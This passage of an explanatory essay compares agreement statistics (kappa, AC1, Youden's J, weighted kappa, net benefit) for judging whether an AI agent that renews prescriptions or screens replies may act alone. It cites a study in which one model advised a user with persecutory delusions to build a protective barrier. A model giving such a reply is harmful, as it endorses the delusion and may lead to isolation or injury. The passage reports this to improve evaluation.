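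The clinic's numbers are more extreme. A fifth agent, V, could stop 100 safe requests and approve all 100 critical ones. It would stop as many requests as the expert does and still agree with the expert 98.0% of the time, the same as Y, which catches 95 of the critical requests. V's kappa would be slightly below zero.

Kappa's dependence on prevalence is also useful for understanding the agent's stops. The next table holds Y's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only how many requests are critical. It includes W, which approves everything, for comparison.

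| Prevalence | W's percent agreement | Y's percent agreement | Y's kappa | Share of Y's stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 96.5% | 0.93 | 98% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 97.7% | 0.88 | 84% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.48 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 0.09 | 5% |

W's agreement rate is higher than Y's when prevalence is below about 2%, although W catches nothing at any prevalence. Y's kappa falls with prevalence because its needless stops come to outnumber its justified ones. This matters to a physician who receives Y's stops, because at a prevalence of 0.1% about 19 in 20 would be false alarms.

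Gwet agrees that depending on prevalence is not in itself a drawback, but objects to how kappa depends on it. In one example, two raters each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so they agree on 82% of patients whatever the prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 when half the patients have the condition and only 0.07 when 1% do. Gwet thinks two accurate raters should score well whether the condition is common or rare.

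Whether that is right depends on how the verdicts will be used. At 1% prevalence, each of these raters says yes to 10.8% of patients, but both say yes to only 1.8%. When one says yes, the other therefore agrees one time in six, compared with 82% of the time at 50% prevalence. Because agreement on a yes is so much lower at 1% prevalence, a kappa of 0.07 is a fair warning for anyone who acts on a yes.

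Even so, kappa is a poor guide to the agent's ability. Agent Y is the same in every row of the table, but its kappa ranges from 0.93 to 0.09. If one clinic reports a kappa of 0.9 and another reports 0.5, their agents may be equally good, and the gap may come from differences between their patients.

### Two repairs that bring the problem back

Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that stay high when agreement is high and one verdict is rare. As Shankar and Bangdiwala recount, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa in 1993. Its formula is

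prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2pₒ − 1

where pₒ is percent agreement as a fraction. With two verdicts, this equals the coefficient S, with its coin-toss baseline. It is also just percent agreement on another scale. A clinic that replaced a threshold of 98.5% agreement with an adjusted kappa of 0.97 would admit exactly the same agents.

Byrt and colleagues did recommend reporting two further numbers with kappa. One, the bias index, is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement as a share of all *N* cases, or (*b* − *c*) / *N*. It is +0.019 for Y, which is too cautious, and negative for W, X and Z, which err towards approving. Reporting this index would help a clinic, but Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often leave out the additional figures.

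The more influential repair is Gwet's AC1. It has the same structure as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (pₒ − pᵧ) / (1 − pᵧ), where pᵧ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two raters' shares of "stop" verdicts. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives the formula from a simple model in which, on each case, a rater either knows the right answer and gives it, or doesn't know and tosses a fair coin. A coin toss matches the other rater's verdict half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one rater guessed.

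Nobody can observe that probability directly, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are spread. A rater who always tossed a coin would give each verdict half the time, so a more even spread suggests more guessing. The estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 for an even spread and nearly 0 when almost every verdict is the same. Halving it gives 2π(1 − π).

AC1 is thus meant to measure how often raters agree once we remove the cases on which they agreed only because somebody guessed. That is a sensible thing to measure for two trained professionals who are both trying to get the answer right. The focus on guessing also helps explain why AC1 did fairly well in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with bars of different lengths, where the raters did guess when they couldn't tell.

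An agent under test may not fit the model. W approves every request, without knowing the answer or tossing a coin, so π is only 0.005 and the estimated probability of guessing is about 2%. The formula then counts nearly all of W's agreement as knowledge.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B. Its numerator is the sum of the squared number of agreements on each verdict, and its denominator is the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each verdict. The table shows all three alternatives for the five agents.

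| Agent | Critical requests stopped | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| W | 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| X | 20 | 99.0% | 0.28 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Y | 95 | 98.0% | 0.48 | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Z | 60 | 99.6% | 0.75 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

On AC1, W scores 0.99 and Y scores 0.98, slightly below V, the agent that always stops the wrong requests. Kappa at least separates V and W from the agents with some skill. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider it an advantage that B and AC1 both stay close to percent agreement when most cases fall in one cell, but for a gate, a correction needs to avoid this.

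Vach and Gerke show why AC1 behaves like this. AC1 compares observed agreement with 2π(1 − π), which is the probability that two unrelated raters disagree if each says yes to a share π of cases. This probability shrinks as one verdict becomes rarer, so for a given agreement rate, AC1 rises as the verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa falls. AC1 can come close to 1 even when the two raters' verdicts are unrelated.

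This matters because AC1 has become popular. Vach and Gerke counted 160 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2021, up from three in 2010, and they describe a journal letter criticising researchers for using kappa instead of AC1. They also object to applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, which tends to be much higher than kappa. By those labels, the agreement between V and the expert would be "almost perfect".

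In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people. Both say yes to 118, one says no to five, and the other says no to two different people. Agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, but Scott's pi, an older statistic related to kappa, is slightly negative. Gwet presents this as a paradox because the raters intuitively seem highly reliable. But they never agree on a no, which matters when the rare verdict is the important one. If no meant "this patient should not get the drug", and the rater who said no to five people were the expert, the other rater would have approved all five.

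Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and suggest always using AC1. Three evaluators read reports of 57 clinical trials and recorded, among other things, whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, and agreement between pairs of evaluators was 89%. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. AC1 can exceed 84% because it is calculated from the pairwise figure. Zec and colleagues regard kappa as misleading and AC1 as plausible.

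All three evaluators agreed on 84% of the trials, but they identified four, zero and six community trials. For both figures to hold, nine different trials must have received the "community" label from at least one evaluator, and only one of the nine received it from two. A researcher who only wanted to know that most trials randomise individuals could rely on these ratings. They would not be reliable enough for finding the community trials, and kappa's 0.04 is the better description of agreement for that purpose.

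### Scoring each verdict separately

In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a simpler remedy called specific agreement, which means calculating agreement separately for each verdict. De Vet and colleagues also recommend it and trace it to Dice in 1945. For the pair of raters who mostly said yes, agreement is 91% on yes and 40% on no. For the even-split pair, it is 84% on yes and 86% on no. These figures resolve the first paradox by showing that the mostly-yes pair has trouble only with no verdicts.

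Specific agreement still changes with prevalence. Y's agreement with the expert on stopping is 49% when 1% of requests are critical and 89% when 10% are. De Vet and colleagues accept this because a clinician can read the number directly as the chance that a colleague would give the same verdict. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula the F1 score.

Specific agreement treats the two raters as equals. A clinic that has decided to treat the expert as correct can measure the agent's performance more directly with sensitivity, the share of critical cases the agent caught, and specificity, the share of safe cases it correctly identified as safe.

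| Agent | Agreement on stopping | Agreement on going ahead | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| X | 29% | 99.5% | 20% | 99.8% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Y | 49% | 99.0% | 95% | 98.0% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Z | 75% | 99.8% | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Y ranks first on sensitivity, ahead of Z, which it did not do on percent agreement or any of the corrected coefficients. Z still does better on agreement on stopping. Specificity alone would be useless here because W has a perfect score.

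The results that Fierce Healthcare reported from Utah's Doctronic pilot allow a rough calculation of the same two figures, assuming, as before, that physicians would have endorsed 69% of everything the agent declined. If the first physician's verdict is taken as correct, the agent stopped about 75% of the requests that physicians would have stopped and let through about 88% of those they would have approved. It recommended renewal for the other quarter of the requests that physicians would have stopped, and physicians questioned these only afterwards. These figures are easier to act on than the overall agreement of 85%, but the 75% still doesn't measure the agent's sensitivity to dangerous requests, which matters most, because few of the requests that physicians would have stopped may have been dangerous.

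### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Two numbers can make a choice awkward, since one agent may have the better sensitivity and another the better specificity. In 1950, W. J. Youden proposed an index for diagnostic tests that combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures always rank agents in the same order. A perfect agent scores 1 on both, while an agent that doesn't distinguish critical cases from safe ones has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

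J does not change with prevalence because sensitivity depends only on the critical cases and specificity depends only on the safe ones. If the clinic received twice as many safe requests of the same kind, Y would needlessly stop twice as many and let twice as many through, so its specificity would stay at 98%.

An agent also cannot raise J by exploiting the fact that most requests are safe. An agent that stops a share *s* of requests at random has a sensitivity of *s* and a specificity of 1 − *s*, so its J is always 0. W is the special case in which *s* is zero. J therefore also addresses the first premise, that an agent's score should beat an unskilled agent's.

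If the expert is right and half of the cases are critical, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa, prevalence-adjusted kappa and J are all equal. J is therefore the kappa the agent would get on a test set with equal numbers of critical and safe cases, provided its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Prevalence-adjusted kappa is badly misleading here because it applies the formula for an evenly split test set to one that is 99% safe.

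*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J and balanced accuracy for choosing AI judges. It describes two judges that checked 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, out of 83 | 63 (76%) | 47 (57%) |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
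| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Accuracy here is percent agreement with the correct labels. A developer who went by accuracy or F1 would choose Judge B, which misses 36 violations, over Judge A, which misses 20. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, would lead to the same choice, since it is 0.42 for B and 0.38 for A. B is more accurate only because it raises 64 fewer false alarms. A judge that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, at 92%.

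Collot and colleagues derive their preference for J from the job that these judges do, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. If a model breaks the rule in a share *x* of its responses, the judge will flag a share

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

The difference a judge measures between two models' rates is J times the true difference. A true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as about 6 points by Judge A and about 5 by Judge B. A judge with a J of 0 would measure no difference between any two models.

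They also ran 100,000 simulated contests in which each measure was used to pick the best of three judges for ranking five models. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. When only 0.5% to 5% of the cases used to test the judges were violations, accuracy became the worst measure. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1, so about half were worse than guessing. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to real judges, but accuracy's poor performance on rare violations is expected from the arithmetic.

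The derivation doesn't carry over directly to an autonomy gate. Individual mistakes by a judge that compares models are acceptable as long as the totals rank the models correctly, but a clinic's agent acts on one patient at a time. J is useful for a gate because a large number of easy cases can't inflate it, though it still hides the mix of errors. Suppose another agent stops all 100 critical requests and 690 safe ones. Its J is 0.93, the same as Y's. At this prevalence, J treats one missed stop as equal to 99 needless ones. That ratio is the number of safe requests per critical one and doesn't account for the harm each error causes. Collot and colleagues advise checking the full table of errors and note that safety teams may care most about finding violations.

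### When critical cases are not all alike

J is stable only if sensitivity and specificity are stable, and these can change with the mix of cases even when prevalence stays the same. Suppose that 80 of the clinic's 100 critical requests are obvious, such as one from a patient who reports heavy bleeding, and 20 are subtle, such as one from a patient whose slowly declining kidney function makes the usual dose too high. If Y catches all of the obvious ones and 15 of the subtle ones, its sensitivity is 95%. At a clinic with the same prevalence but 20 obvious critical requests and 80 subtle ones, Y would be just as good at catching each kind, but its sensitivity would fall to 80% and it would miss 20 critical requests instead of 5.

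A study of AI replies to people with psychosis shows how much variation an overall figure can hide. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) turned clinical case descriptions into 16 messages from users with delusions or hallucinations and collected 64 replies from four AI models. With advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply was unsafe, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Two people answered all seven questions for each reply, making 448 judgments each. The kappa between them was 0.80, and they settled their differences by discussion.

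Three AI judges then answered the same questions, and the researchers treated their majority vote as a jury's answer. The jury's overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, or "substantial" on the usual scale, but kappa for individual questions ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The jury was best at noticing when a reply failed to recommend professional help, which is easy to check, and worst at recognising replies that encouraged or embellished the delusion.

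That weak spot is serious. One user in the study believed that hostile forces were trying to kill them and steal their powers, and one model advised creating a protective barrier. Reese and colleagues warn that a user who took such advice could become isolated or physically harmed. An organisation that saw only the overall 0.74 might let the jury screen replies on its own, without knowing that the jury was least reliable on this kind of reply.

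The evidence is limited because there were only 64 replies for each question and the two human raters had no clinical training. Reese and colleagues suggest that the question about embellishing was too abstract, which may well explain the low kappa. But kappa also falls when one answer is rare, so a kappa of 0.34 alone can't show whether the jury missed harmful replies or flagged harmless ones. Sensitivity and specificity for each question would show how often it did each.

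Pooling different questions can also raise kappa. Suppose two raters each say yes to 95% of the cases on one question and 5% on another, but each chooses those cases at random. Their kappa on each question is zero. If a researcher pools equal numbers of answers to both questions, the raters agree 90.5% of the time and say yes to half of all cases, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. The pooled kappa is high only because both raters know which question usually gets a yes.

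The same could happen with prescriptions. If physicians nearly always approve renewals of one drug and nearly always stop renewals of another, an agent could get a high overall kappa by deciding from the drug's name alone, even if it missed every patient who had started to bleed. To detect this failure, a clinic would have to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of critical case, such as patients on apixaban with signs of internal bleeding.

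## When one error is far worse than another

The third premise, that all disagreements are about equally bad, is false at the clinic, where a missed stop can injure a patient and a needless one usually causes only a delay. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two errors separately, but a clinic choosing one agent must still decide how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one missed stop.

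### Expected cost and break-even ratios

The usual way to combine the two errors is to multiply the number of each by its cost:

expected cost = missed stops × cost of a missed stop + needless stops × cost of a needless stop

The harm from an error, which includes lost money and time, is how much worse things turn out than if the agent had decided correctly. For a missed stop, the comparison is with the agent catching the case. Only the ratio between the harms from the two errors affects which agent comes out best, so the table counts a needless stop as 1 and tries four values for a missed stop. The last row shows a clinic that grants no autonomy, so all 9,900 safe requests wait for a physician.

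| Agent | Missed stop costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 100 | Costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| X | 100 | 820 | 8,020 | 80,020 |
| Y | 200 | 245 | 695 | 5,195 |
| Z | 40 | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| No autonomy | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

For the four agents, the first column is the number of disagreements with the expert. A clinic that picks the agent with the highest percent agreement is therefore picking the one that would do the least harm if both errors were equally bad. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the general result that accuracy, which is percent agreement with the correct verdicts, equals 1 minus twice the expected cost per case when each error is assigned a cost of one half. They point out that judging a criminal-sentencing tool by its accuracy means treating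 wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

The assumption is common in research too. Flores and colleagues had a language model sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers, used in more than half of the relevant papers.

Suppose a missed stop does *k* times as much harm as a needless one. The break-even ratio for two agents is the value of *k* at which their errors do equal harm. X's errors do 80*k* + 20 units of harm and Y's do 5*k* + 195. These are equal when *k* is 175/75, or about 2.3, and Y is better than X above that ratio. Z's errors do 40*k* units of harm, so Y is better than Z when *k* is above 195/35, or about 5.6. Z is better than W and X at any ratio, because it misses fewer critical requests than either and never stops a safe one.

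Y ranks last of the four by percent agreement, which is right only if a missed stop is no more than about twice as bad as a needless one. Few physicians would say an internal bleed is at most twice as bad as a short wait. If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a needless one, agent W is slightly worse than no autonomy, though it passes a gate set at 98.5% agreement. Y is better than no autonomy until a missed stop is about 1,940 times as bad.

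Legion's thresholds in Utah have the same weakness. In the first stage, an agent that made four dangerous approvals would pass, while one that made five needless stops would fail.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance but doesn't weight errors by how serious they are, and it also ranks Z (0.75) above Y (0.48). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and found that accuracy, kappa, F1 and balanced accuracy all score yes-or-no decisions without accounting for how much worse one kind of error is than another.

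### Similar scores, different errors

Real systems with nearly the same score can make very different errors. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on South Korean fire-safety law. In one test, the models answered 3,395 multiple-choice questions. They were given both relevant legal documents and could reply that a question was unanswerable.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
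|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 86.1% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 1.3% | 13.4% |

Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o but gave wrong answers seven times as often. The documents contained the answer, so declining to give it was like a needless stop. GPT-4o is the better choice if a wrong answer is more than 1.1 times as bad as no answer, and in fire safety a wrong answer is surely much worse than that. Both models are now old, but the same problem arises with any pair of models scored this way.

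Chae and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether its own answers to real questions from the public were correct, by comparing them with the National Fire Agency's official replies. Two of the researchers marked the same answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them 88.3% of the time. It rejected answers that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted answers that they rejected in only 0.9%. It was too strict, partly because it marked answers down for giving more detail than a brief official reply.

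A second judge with these two figures swapped would accept wrong answers in 10.8% of cases and reject good ones in 0.9%. Its percent agreement would still be 88.3%, and its kappa would still be about 0.74, because swapping the two kinds of error leaves the kappa formula unchanged. But for every 100 answers, the second judge would let about 11 wrong ones through to people asking about sprinklers and fire exits, while the first would let through about one. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the second judge's errors would do more than five times as much harm.

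The two researchers who did the marking had no legal training and relied on the official replies, so their marks are not expert verdicts. They did agree closely with each other (kappa = 0.88).

### The ratio hidden in Youden's J

Youden's J ranks Y first without asking anyone for a weight. But it does contain one, which becomes visible when J is written in terms of errors:

J = 1 − (missed stops / critical cases) − (needless stops / safe cases)

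At the clinic, each missed stop lowers J by 1/100 and each needless stop lowers it by 1/9,900, which is where the ratio of 99 to 1 comes from. In general, the ratio is

(1 − prevalence) / prevalence

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derives this weighting and objects that it changes with how common the disease is. J counts one missed case as three false alarms when 25% of patients have the disease, but one false alarm as three missed cases when 75% have it. Youden wrote that the two errors are equally undesirable under his index, which is true only if half the patients are ill. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who values a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

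Collot and colleagues list equal treatment of the two classes among the merits of J. But when one class is 99 times as large as the other, J gives each case in the smaller class 99 times as much weight as a case in the larger one. A clinic should choose that ratio deliberately instead of letting the class sizes set it.

In the worked example, J's ratio happens to be close to the 100 to 1 used above. If one request in ten were critical, a missed stop would count in J as only nine needless ones, although a bleed would be just as dangerous. The agent from the previous section that stops all 100 critical requests and 690 safe ones has the same J as Y. Their weighted error totals are equal at exactly 99 to 1. A clinic that puts the ratio at 50 to 1 should choose Y (445 against 690), and one that puts it at 200 to 1 should choose the other agent (690 against 1,195).

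Smits accepts J for some purposes. In screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, it makes sense to weight missed cases heavily. Smits objects to researchers using J by default.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended his own statistic to disagreements of unequal seriousness. The formula is

κ_w = 1 − (Σ *w* × *o*) / (Σ *w* × *e*)

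The sums run over every combination of the two raters' verdicts. For each combination, *o* is the number of cases observed, *e* is the number expected by chance, and *w* is a weight for how bad the disagreement is, which is zero when the raters agree. The user has to supply the other weights.

With two verdicts, that means choosing one ratio, the weight of a missed stop to that of a needless one. Y stops 2.9% of requests, and an agent that stopped as many at random would on average miss 97.1 stops and make 287.1 needless ones. At a ratio of 100 to 1, Y's weighted errors total 695 and the random agent's total 9,997.1, so Y's weighted kappa is 1 − 695 / 9,997.1, or 0.93. Calculated the same way, Z scores 0.60, X scores 0.20 and W scores 0. These scores are almost exactly the agents' J values. At 99 to 1 they would be identical, because J is itself a weighted kappa, as Smits shows.

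Weighted kappa is more useful when there are more than two verdicts. If an agent can renew a prescription, refer it to a physician or send the patient to an emergency department, there are six possible disagreements, and an evaluator can give by far the largest weight to renewing when the patient needed emergency care. *Proof-of-Concept Machine Learning Framework for Arboviral Disease Classification Using Literature-Derived Synthetic Data* uses weighted kappa for a model that distinguishes dengue, Zika, chikungunya and influenza, with weights meant to penalise the most dangerous confusions.

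A study can report a "weighted kappa" even if nobody considered which error is worse. The standard linear and quadratic weights depend only on how far apart two verdicts are on a scale, not on the direction of the disagreement. When there are only two possible verdicts, these weights therefore give the same result as ordinary kappa.

A clinic that can't decide on a weight could calculate kappa at both extremes, as *Disease identification based on ambulatory drugs dispensation and in-hospital ICD-10 diagnoses* does when it compares two sources of information on patients' illnesses. If only missed stops count, Y's kappa is 0.95 and Z's is 0.60. If only needless stops count, Y's is 0.32 and Z's is 1. The clinic learns far more from these pairs than from the single figures of 0.48 and 0.75.

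### Net benefit and decision curves

Physicians may find it hard to put a number on how much worse one error is than the other. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) derives this ratio from the level of risk at which a physician would act. Here, that level is the threshold probability *p*, and the agent should stop a case if its chance of being critical is at least *p*.

The threshold *p* implies a ratio *k*, which is how many times worse it is to go ahead with a critical request than to stop one that isn't critical. When a request's chance of being critical is exactly *p*, stopping and going ahead are equally good. Going ahead has an expected harm of *p* × *k*, and stopping has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × 1, so *k* = (1 − *p*) / *p*. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a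 doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Net benefit then credits an agent for the critical cases it stops and deducts its needless stops at that exchange rate:

net benefit = (critical cases stopped / *n*) − (needless stops / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

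where *n* is the number of cases. At 100 to 1 the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Y's net benefit is 0.0095 − 0.0195/100, or about 0.0093. In other words, Y is as useful as an agent that caught 93 of the 100 critical requests and never stopped a safe one. The equivalent figure is 60 for Z, about 20 for X and 0 for W. For a clinic that stops everything, it is 1. At any given threshold, net benefit ranks agents in the same order as expected cost.

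A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people who disagree about the right threshold can see whether their disagreement affects the choice. In the worked example, Y has the highest net benefit at every threshold between about 0.05% and 15%, and Z is best above that. So the clinic only has to ask its physicians whether they would want to see a request with a 15% chance of seriously harming the patient. If they would, Y is the best of the four agents.

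### Severe errors in medical advice

So far every missed stop has counted as equally bad, which is also a simplification. Suppose that each of Y's five missed stops killed a patient, while each of Z's 40 caused an injury from which the patient recovered. If an injury is as bad as 100 needless stops, Z is the better choice for anyone who thinks a death is more than 7.6 times as bad as an injury.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark that grades errors in AI medical advice by severity. Its 100 cases, in ten specialties, come from questions that physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients, with details changed to hide the patients' identities. It also includes 1,000 variants in which some irrelevant fact is different. For these cases, the benchmark lists 4,249 actions a physician might take, such as ordering a test or starting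 a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action for whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and for how much harm would follow from doing it wrongly or failing to do it.

The current version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

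In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving it more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. A simple count of disagreements would give Gemini's advice the same weight as ordering an unnecessary blood test.

The high share of omissions is a particular problem for gates that rely on agreement. A physician asked whether an agent's recommendations are sound may agree with every one and not notice that an essential step is missing. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

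The severe-harm rates are not rates of injury in practice. The cases were difficult enough for a physician to have consulted a specialist, and the rates assume that someone follows the advice and does nothing more. The AI grader also often counted a step as omitted when the answer implied but didn't state it. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues classed an error as severe only if all three physicians did.

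### Are severity weights too subjective?

In their overall score, Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They tried a grid of possible weights and took the lowest ones at which a small change barely affected the ranking of the models. They did not ask people how bad each kind of harm is. Their method is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A gate has to pass or fail a single agent, so it needs weights that reflect how much worse one harm is than another.

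The physicians' ratings are also open to dispute. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance, but they count three physicians' ratings as concordant if they fall within three adjacent points on a nine-point scale. For an action that the patient needed, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving it out would do mild, moderate and severe harm. Three physicians could give all three answers and still count as concordant, although severe harm is weighted 24 times as heavily as mild harm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of harm are subjective and that those for severe harm are especially noisy.

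Other researchers have found it hard to choose how much weight to give each kind of error. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a study of mental-health questionnaires, gives a formula for weighting the two errors but reports that their consequences were difficult to compare. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says the gains and losses from medical decisions are impossible to measure in most applications.

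A clinic cannot avoid these difficulties by using percent agreement, which weights the two kinds of error equally. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, and an implausible one in medicine. *Composite endpoints for malaria case-management*, which weighs untreated malaria against unnecessary treatment, describes its weights as subjective but at least explicit and easy to change. Vickers and colleagues add that a model is useless for making decisions if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low. An agent that stops some requests and approves others already acts on such a judgement, even if nobody has written it down.

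The weights also don't have to be exact, but a clinic needs a range it can defend. If its physicians judge a missed stop to be anywhere from 20 to 500 times as bad as a needless one, Y is the best of the four agents, and they don't have to agree on an exact number. Knowing only which error is more important to avoid is not enough, though Smits suggests it is. If a missed stop were three times as bad as a needless one, it would clearly be the worse error, but Z would still do less harm overall than Y.

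Van Calster and colleagues describe a real example. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons decide how extensively to operate. Clinicians from several countries gave risk thresholds for major surgery from 5% to 40%, implying that some thought a missed cancer 19 times as bad as unnecessary major surgery and others only 1.5 times. Over that whole range, the model had a higher net benefit than treating all tumours as malignant or treating none as malignant. The clinicians could therefore agree to use it while disagreeing about how much worse a missed cancer is.

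Sometimes the range is too wide to show which agent is better. Physicians who put the ratio between 50 and 200 can't choose between Y and the agent that stops 690 safe requests, because the better choice changes at 99. They then have to argue about values, and it is better to do that openly than to settle the question with a formula.

### Fixed limits and harms that should not be traded

A deeper objection is that some harms should not be traded off against others at all. On this view, no number of short waits is as bad as a death, so a method that lets enough waits outweigh a death is wrong, whatever weights it uses.

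Taken literally, this makes a missed stop infinitely bad, so the only acceptable agent is one that never misses, which in practice means no autonomy. That may be right for some drugs, and Utah's regulators moved in that direction when they proposed taking flecainide off the list that Doctronic's agent may renew. As a general rule, though, it leaves out the harm that stopping can do. A patient whose apixaban renewal is held up may run out of the drug and have a stroke. Because either error can lead to a death, the two risks still have to be compared.

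Wu and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody did anything in each case in their study, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any system they tested. However, the realistic alternative to an agent is usually a physician who answers later, so the 37% overstates the harm from withholding autonomy.

The objection is more convincing against using a single total. At 100 to 1, an agent could make up for 50 additional missed stops by avoiding 5,000 needless ones. The patients it harmed would not be the ones spared a wait, and nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the exchange. A regulator can reasonably refuse this, even if the total is the same.

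The alternative is to set a fixed limit on the worst errors, such as requiring an agent to catch at least 90% of critical cases, however well it does on the rest. Y meets this requirement, but Z does not. With a fixed limit, nobody has to agree on how to weight the worst errors, and an agent cannot make up for dangerous approvals by approving safe cases quickly.

Van Calster and colleagues say that a demand for 90% sensitivity sounds reasonable but has no basis in decision analysis, because the number of false alarms needed to achieve it depends on the model and on the prevalence. In the clinic, suppose one agent catches 89 of the 100 critical requests and needlessly stops 10 safe ones, while another catches 90 and needlessly stops 9,000. The rule admits only the second agent, although that agent spares the physicians hardly any work. This choice makes sense only if missing a critical request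 is at least 8,990 times as bad as needlessly stopping a safe one. Once an agent reaches 90%, however, the rule gives it no further credit, even for catching 99%.

This criticism rules out using a limit as the only test, but a clinic can combine a limit with expected cost. It could first reject any agent that makes too many of the worst errors, then choose the remaining agent with the lowest expected cost, provided that this is lower than the expected cost of having no autonomy. The limit protects patients from a trade they would not accept, and the cost comparison excludes an agent that meets the limit by stopping nearly everything. The clinic still has to make a value judgement when it sets the limit, but physicians and patients may find it easier to discuss how many dangerous approvals they would tolerate in 10,000 than how many short waits are as bad as one bleed.

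## What a sample of reviewed cases can show about rare errors

The worked example gives each agent's errors on all 10,000 requests, so the clinic could compare the agents exactly. A real clinic has to estimate those errors from the requests its physicians have reviewed. The fourth premise is that the physicians have reviewed enough requests to reveal rare but serious errors.

### Only the critical cases count

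Suppose physicians review 500 random requests, the same number as the visits behind Doctronic's 99.2%, and agree with the agent on 496. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's overall agreement is then about 98.0% to 99.8%. This interval is narrow, so a manager might well conclude that 500 cases are enough.

At a prevalence of 1%, however, only about five of the 500 requests are critical. The other 495 show how often the agent stops safe requests, but only those five bear on its sensitivity. If it stops all five, its observed sensitivity is 100%. Yet an agent that catches only 55% of critical requests would also stop all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 55%. In general, when an agent stops all *m* critical cases in a sample,

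lower bound on sensitivity = 0.05^(1/*m*)

The agent is probably better than this bound. Y would stop all five critical requests in 77% of such samples and Z in only 8%, so stopping all five favours Y but doesn't rule out Z. Y would miss at least one in the other 23%. Such samples contain five critical requests on average, and about one in eight contains two or fewer.

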